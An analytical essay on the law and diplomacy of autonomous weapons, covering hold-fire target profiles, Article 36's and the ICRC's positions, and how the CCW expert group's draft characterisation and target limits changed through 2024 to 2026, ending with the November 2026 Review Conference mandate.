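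Designers could also give a weapon profiles of things it must not hit. It might attack a vehicle with a certain heat and shape unless it also detected a red cross or red crescent, or it might deactivate when an ambulance entered the target area. Sari describes a broader version in which the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This would avoid automating the proportionality judgement, but it would make the weapon considerably less useful militarily.

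Article 36 objects that such a system reverses the presumption of civilian status. Attackers should assume that things are civilian unless they have evidence to the contrary, but this weapon would spare only what it recognised as protected, so civilians would have to identify themselves to it. The protective emblems could also lose credibility if fighters learned that displaying one stopped certain weapons from striking.

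A hold-fire profile can fail in the same two ways as a target profile. It may miss an ambulance whose markings are hidden, since many types of vehicle serve as ambulances, or it may match something else and stop a lawful attack. The commander would have to predict how the two profiles will interact. Article 36 also fears that armies would trust the safeguard and use the weapon in places they know little about, which might increase the total number of attacks.

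That last objection is a prediction about how armies will behave, and Article 36 offers no data for it. If an army used the weapon in the same places as before, a working hold-fire function could only reduce the number of civilian objects it struck. Article 36's proposed remedy is consistent with this, since it would let users have the function but not let them assume in their legal assessment that it would work. Most participants in the workshop that Bruun and colleagues describe would similarly accept programming "doubt" into a weapon as an extra fail-safe, but not as a replacement for human judgement. The ICRC also holds that built-in technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

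Article 36 makes a concession for missile defence at sea. A ship's system might automatically stop firing when it detected, from an aircraft's radar signature, that the aircraft was about to cross the line of fire. Article 36 thinks people could manage the difficulties in this setting because it is comparatively controlled and protected objects are likely to appear there in only a few recognisable ways. Its condition is that the crew must not treat the feature as a reason to leave the system running continuously or to watch it less closely.

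## The argument in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in Geneva since 2014. The treaty's parties held three informal meetings of experts before setting up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC and campaign groups can contribute to the discussion, but only states can make decisions.

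States at the Geneva talks decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a proposal, even one that a hundred governments support. But the countries that build autonomous weapons have accepted the text that remains at the end, and they might not accept a treaty that other states wrote without them.

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to list what an agreement might contain without deciding whether the agreement would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work and wrote successive drafts known as the rolling text. In Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called the text his "best guess". The drafts included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus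 until everything has reached consensus", so a provision that had been in the text for a year could still be dropped in the final week.

### How target profiles entered the talks

In March 2016, Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke on "meaningful human control over individual attacks" at an ICRC meeting near Geneva, a talk listed in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The phrase raises a difficulty because someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what the individual strikes will be. A month later, at the CCW, Heather Roff distinguished the "what" from the "where and when", a distinction Moyes later adopted.

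Article 36 brought the idea of target profiles to the GGE in a statement at the March 2019 session. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, describes that August's discussion paper as building on this statement. He argues that profiles are technically necessary for any system that finds and strikes targets by itself, and that operators rely on them to understand what the system can do. Britain, which saw no need for a treaty, used similar language at the March session when it spoke of limiting "target sets or profiles".

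In a draft of June 2019, the GGE's chair wrote that limits of this kind help to make a weapon predictable but do not by themselves ensure that its use is lawful. The reservation was sound, because even if users may aim only at certain targets, other objects may still match the profile. Later drafts mostly adopted the idea as a limit on "types of targets", which does not solve this problem.

### Which weapons the talks cover

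States also disagreed about which weapons any limits would apply to. France and Germany wanted the talks to cover only future, fully autonomous systems, while Switzerland held that simple weapons could qualify too. Under the narrower scope, cases of civilian vehicles setting off anti-vehicle mines would have been irrelevant, but on the Swiss view they are early examples of the same problem. The narrower scope would also have suited states with autonomous weapons already in service, since new rules would not have applied to those weapons.

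The rolling text moved towards the Swiss view. In July 2024 it characterised an autonomous weapon as one that "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further intervention by an operator. This description fits a mine, but the chair excluded mines in a separate sentence. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), Article 36 pointed out the inconsistency, though it accepted that other treaties already deal with mines. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, omits the sentence on mines and only allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

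States spent two years debating whether a weapon must also "identify" its target to count as autonomous. They dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December, as Aurel Sari recounts in Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The word helps states that want to exclude simple weapons, because a pressure plate arguably identifies nothing. Sari objected to it because the machine never does all of the identifying. People do part of it when they construct the target profile and decide how confident a match must be.

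At the GGE's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, states had to distinguish weapons that find their own targets from weapons that home in on a target someone has picked. The draft characterisation excluded a system when the people behind the attack had determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". If "enemy tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, most weapons that fire at objects matching a target profile would have been excluded.

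Norway offered a reading that would prevent this, according to an unofficial automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under that reading, an enemy vehicle with a certain licence plate would be a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a certain road would be a specific group. A vehicle would not belong to such a group just because it was an enemy vehicle.

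Some delegations wanted to narrow the exclusion further because, according to a UN transcript of the first day, they worried that leaving out fire-and-forget systems would make the characterisation too narrow. The chair therefore proposed excluding a weapon only if people had also determined the "moment of engagement". Israel objected that what matters is who determines the target, not when the strike happens. China argued that the phrase would bring in many weapons it does not consider autonomous, because users of passively activated weapons, which have existed since the First World War, can't know the moment in advance.

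On 4 September, before the GGE adopted the paragraph, its chair, in den Bosch, put on record an interpretation that mentions no such condition. According to the UN transcript, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the characterisation still covers the system. It therefore covers a weapon that searches an area for anything matching a profile of armoured vehicles. The chair's interpretation does not settle whether a class can be a "specific military objective" under the rule on indiscriminate attacks.

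The American military makes a similar distinction in practice. A missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a specific tank, and autonomous when it loiters over an area and selects a tank itself. The GGE's version is harder to apply because its main sentence depends on what a system can do, while its exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack.

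The adopted report, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". This description does not require artificial intelligence and is not limited to future weapons. The Swiss view prevailed on this point, although states can still exclude types of weapon later.

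Under In den Bosch's interpretation, the words about loss of life do not exclude most weapons aimed at objects, because a system capable of killing remains covered when it is used only to destroy things. A munition designed to hit vehicles would normally qualify, whether or not anyone is inside the vehicle it hits.

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the newer wording, "operating together", is looser and could cover a network in which different sensors and computers contribute to each strike, but in den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. The looser reading is close to Article 36's definition, which is based on process.

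### What happened to the limits on targets

The drafts of 2024 and 2025 differed considerably in what they asked of states.

| Subject | 26 July 2024 | 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | States "must" limit them | States "should" limit or otherwise restrict them, and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Duration and area | States "must" limit both | States "should" limit or otherwise restrict both, and keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" |
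| Users' understanding | Tests should give operators "a reliable expectation" of performance in the anticipated circumstances | States should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects |
| Predictability | Effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately |
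| The term "target profile" | Absent | Absent |

The later draft weakened the limits on targets, duration and area by changing "must" to "should". But it also added a restriction to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term and has an uncertain meaning. The ICRC treats it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A government might instead read it as covering any military objective, including a civilian truck that soldiers are using, in which case the restriction would add little to existing law.

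Article 36 addressed overbreadth directly in its comments on the July 2024 draft, noting that limiting the types of targets "could reduce the range of unintended objects" within a weapon's target profile, such as civilian vehicles that resemble the intended military ones. This would work only if states chose the permitted types with the profiles in mind. Allowing attacks on warships but not on lorries would remove many false positives, whereas allowing attacks on all military vehicles might remove hardly any.

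The organisation also wanted users to understand what would trigger a strike in the specific circumstances where they planned to use the weapon. It treated training, testing and predictability as parts of this requirement. The four words about predictability in the July 2024 draft were missing in December 2025 but had returned by June 2026, now applied to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This was probably the most useful change of the final year for a commander who needs to know what else a learned profile will match.

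The draft report of July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In August the ICRC asked states to restore it in clearer words, as a restriction to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC also wanted to add its proposed ban on weapons that target people, which is where it uses the term "target profile". Otherwise it urged states to preserve the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations, and insisted that they not weaken the characterisation or reduce its scope.

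In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September. The main changes he described in the UN transcript included neither of the ICRC's additions, but he had altered the provision on understanding. He said it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, so states would instead ensure that it "can be understood". He described the adopted requirement in the same way a week later, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

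Read literally, the new wording requires less of states. If an engineer's test report showed that a profile matches a local make of minibus, anyone who read it could understand the weapon's effects, but the officer who activates the weapon might never have seen the report. Article 36 had wanted that officer to know what the profile matches.

It is less clear what happened to the limits on types of targets, duration and area. They were probably still in the draft in August, because the ICRC complained then about the loss of the restriction to military objectives by nature but not about these limits, and it wanted states to keep all the detailed measures on human control. On the evening of 3 September, In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human control into informal talks. Austria said the following week that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental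 changes at the last minute.

Under one of the deleted paragraphs, states were not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it because it sounded like treaty language, while in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations.

A more general rule may cover part of what was lost. The drafts from all three years prohibited using autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as IHL requires. A commander who doesn't know that buses match the profile can hardly anticipate the effects of using it. But the rule refers back to IHL, so the disagreements about how much certainty IHL requires also apply to this rule.

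Before the report was adopted, Turkey put on record that every "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound. Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of much of the detailed law on verifying targets and indiscriminate attacks. The United States reminded the session that delegations are parties to different treaties.

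Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the final report does not "fully reflect the breadth of progress" in the GGE but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Article 36 had predicted in 2024 that states would weaken the text and were unlikely to agree on it. The first prediction largely came true, at least for the rules on targets, but states did agree on the text.

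### Two more years of talks

The GGE's report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 endorse the set of elements and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue.

Many states wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. By August, over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Halfway through the conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that more states supported binding rules in general.

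Austria, among the most insistent of the European proponents, told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and asked for negotiations on a new protocol to the CCW. Belgium saw the GGE's text as a foundation from which "the only way to build" was up. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and wanted to keep its two tiers, which ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. France and Britain were more cautious. France stressed that the text was not a treaty but said it contained the core of what was needed, and Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support within the CCW.

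Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition. It told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full, that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war. It wanted the GGE to continue as a forum for discussion. Turkey likewise opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

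The United States was more positive about the text. It told the GGE in September that the draft dealt well with both prohibitions and regulation and was robust enough to move the conversation forward, and that the remaining work was mainly to state the law accurately. But in November the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the call for legally binding rules, which around 100 countries supported, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

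The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent hours of the last night on a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. According to AFP's account in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate".

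The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

Thöni expects the next two years to clarify which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. Supporters of restricting targets to military objectives by nature will have another chance to propose it, but they will again need the consent of every party. Some observers and former military officials therefore think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW, and Article 36 had already pointed to the UN General Assembly in 2024. No single government could veto a treaty there, but the treaty would not bind governments that refused to join, possibly including several of the countries that make the weapons.
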